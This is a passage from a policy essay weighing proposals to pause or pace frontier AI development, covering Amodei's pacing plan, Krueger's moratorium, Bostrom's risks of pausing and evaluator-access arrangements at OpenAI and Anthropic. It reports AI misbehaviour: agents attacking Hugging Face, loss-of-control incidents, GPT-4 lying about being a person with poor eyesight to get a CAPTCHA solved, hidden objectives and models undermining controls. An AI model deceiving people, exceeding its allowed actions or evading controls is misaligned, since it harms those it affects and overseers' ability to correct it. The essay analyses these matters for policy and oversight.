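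### Bacteria and gold mines

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because its supporters couldn't answer the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then could not act coherently in the world or do much deceiving, cheating or hacking. Trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

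He is right that the value of a delay depends on what people can do with it. In 2025, auditors could look for a hidden objective that Anthropic had planted in a model, and in 2026 investigators could read what OpenAI's agents had written to one another as they attacked Hugging Face. Nobody could have learned as much from GPT-4. Bostrom argues for pausing late for the same reason.

But research on models was only part of what the 2023 letter proposed. Its signatories also wanted auditors, rules and a competent regulator, and lawyers can draft a reporting rule without an advanced model to study. When the 2026 incidents came, companies had to invent arrangements for outside evaluators in a hurry. Six months in 2023 might have been enough to start building these institutions, or people might have spent the time arguing about them. Amodei also slightly exaggerates how harmless the old models were.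 In a test before its release, GPT-4 told a worker it had hired online that it was a person with poor eyesight, so that he would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Testers had prompted the model, and the lie was small, but it gave researchers something to study.

Amodei's argument could also justify putting off a slowdown forever, because next year's models will be even better to study than this year's, which may seem primitive by comparison. To avoid this, he has to identify a period when models are capable enough to teach researchers something but not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. He thinks that period is now. In his view, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Bostrom would usually wait for a system capable of superintelligence, while Krueger thinks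 the danger is already too great to continue. They disagree more about when the useful period ends than about whether it exists.

How much companies would have to slow down to gain Amodei's extra year or two depends on how close models are to critical levels of capability:

| Time to critical models at today's speed | Speed needed to gain one year | Speed needed to gain two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | One-third | One-fifth |
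| 12 months | One-half | One-third |

These figures come from simple division, since work that takes a year at full speed takes two years at half speed. They assume that progress would otherwise be steady. If it is accelerating, companies would have to slow down even more.

AI progress does seem to be accelerating. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, and *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the increase to AI's help with the research, and none of it to faster growth in the computing power used for training. On those figures, halving Anthropic's speed would only return it to roughly its early 2025 pace. Amodei says that progress under pacing "will still seem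 fast", which is believable if the speed is halved but less so if it is cut to a fifth.

### Krueger and Zuckerberg

David Krueger, who researches AI at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that regulation is not enough and called for "an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development". He objects to pacing because companies would still be building AI that might kill everyone, only later. If nobody learns to control it in the time gained, pacing leads to the same disaster.

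Amodei's gold mine argument supports Krueger more than Amodei allows, because researchers could still study all the current models during a moratorium, and might do so for years without running out of questions. Amodei can reply that some problems appear only in more capable models, and that a moratorium on American companies would let China take the lead. An international moratorium would avoid giving China that advantage, but Washington and Beijing have both rejected even a slower pace.

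Krueger's "indefinite" halt need not be permanent, but it needs a condition for ending, because the lack of one is the most obvious sign of excessive caution. He could borrow the condition in the 2025 statement against superintelligence, which requires both scientific agreement and public support. With that condition, a full halt would be prudent if Krueger is right about the danger, but timid if the danger is closer to 1 per cent and research is removing it quickly.

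Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary because companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. He says Meta delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same. This is real evidence for his view. A company whose agent wrecked customers' computers would lose those customers, and a company that can delay one product may delay another.

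But these incentives are weakest for the largest harms. A company's owners can lose no more than they invested. If a company worth $1.5 trillion caused $15 trillion of damage, they would bear at most a tenth of it. The people who run the company would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, which should make them careful. But they may expect a rival to take the same risk if they don't, in which case holding back would lose them the market without making them any safer.

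The summer's incidents also count against Zuckerberg's argument. OpenAI already had commercial reasons to stop its agents from attacking another company, but they attacked one anyway. California has since sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general says the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and he blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. A court has yet to test those claims.

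Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, also dislikes the choice between slowing down and speeding up. He prefers enforceable standards, containment and outside evaluation. These could suit Zuckerberg as well as Amodei, since a company with safe models would pass and continue releasing them. But a standard strict enough to matter will sometimes delay a release, and Suleyman's approach is then a form of pacing.

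### How a pause can backfire

A pause can also make things worse. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen, besides delaying cures, and calls them "many and quite plausible".

If careful companies stop AI research, less careful ones may continue it, or governments may carry it on in secret. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes John Strand, who owns a computer security firm, as saying that slowing down only works if each side believes the other will do it too. A government might also exempt its armed forces, and the work would then continue with less public scrutiny and more focus on weapons.

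These objections are strong against a pause by one country but weaker against an agreement between the few countries that could build frontier models. Bostrom suggests that America and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle. Grace adds that people often coordinate without a world government. Almost no country allows human cloning, though no global police force prevents it. The comparison is limited, since few people expect cloning to bring the military or commercial gains they expect from AI. But Grace rightly criticises some of her colleagues for planning a perfectly good superintelligence while thinking it delusional to try to persuade people not to build a bad one.

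A pause could also lead to a dangerous jump when training resumes. Suppose better chips and algorithms triple the effective computing power a company gets from the same budget each year. After three years without training, its next model could be equivalent to one trained with 27 times the computing power of its last, and nobody would have experience with the models in between. A government could reduce this danger by raising the permitted size in steps after the pause. It could also restrict chips and algorithms, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, but that would require controlling much more of the economy.

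Bostrom worries about that control. Inspecting a few hundred data centres would not require watching ordinary people. But as algorithms improve, dangerous models may need fewer chips, until someone could train or run one on equipment at home. Enforcing a ban might then mean inspecting private homes. This is a strong objection to very long bans, but a very weak one to a pause of a year or two.

Some of the damage would be political. If people demand a pause, don't get one, and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop believing them. The 2023 letter calling for a pause may have had this effect. Supporters can protect themselves by saying exactly what they expect to happen and by when, so that an uneventful year counts against them only if they predicted otherwise. Bostrom also fears that campaigns for a pause could make a few people violent, or push AI companies to unite against critics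 and ignore their own safety researchers.

He warns that a pause could be extended endlessly, and compares this to a man who has resolved to swim but keeps putting off getting into the cold water. If a pause expired unless a legislature voted to renew it, each further delay would at least require a decision.

Bostrom worries least about a pause in which the leading company uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new police or treaty, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But the lead is currently only a few months, so the pause would be short. Government moratoriums could last longer but carry more of the dangers on his list, and a tightly enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent.

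His list is a good guide to designing a pause, but its length doesn't show that a pause would do more harm than good. Someone could write an equally long list of the possible harms of racing ahead, and several entries would be the same. An unrestrained race can also put AI under military control, provoke a rival country and lead to an accident that frightens governments into a permanent ban.

### What became of the pledges

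Amodei's September 2026 plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

By December, only evaluators' access had progressed far, and OpenAI's version was narrower than Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*,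 its staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but says the way it embeds them doesn't meet Altman's commitment. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, complains that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations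 exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The terms do contain one good protection. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and that Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. A first attempt may deserve some patience. But Apollo's access is temporary, lasting four months, and OpenAI linked the scheme to the voluntary White House accord it had signed in September, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise.

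METR's study of research speed at Anthropic shows how much speed the company would have to give up under the pacing Amodei called for. The study came from an arrangement made before his essay, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said it was separate from the promised evaluators. It therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic has kept that promise. The study found that progress had nearly doubled, but this doesn't show that Amodei broke his word, since most of the period it covers came before he called for pacing.

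Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, which is a proper concern for a company that wants the industry to slow down. But withholding them also protects a trade secret, and by Aristotle's second rule a company should be most suspicious of safety arguments that serve its own interests.

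Anthropic has thresholds that are supposed to trigger extra precautions, but METR disagreed with it about whether it had crossed one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already passed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as interpreting the evidence to mean that Anthropic had also crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said the company would soon publish its own view. A stopping point is much less useful if the company that profits from continuing decides whether it has been reached. Amodei's evaluators would help by reporting what they see, but his plan doesn't let them stop a training run.
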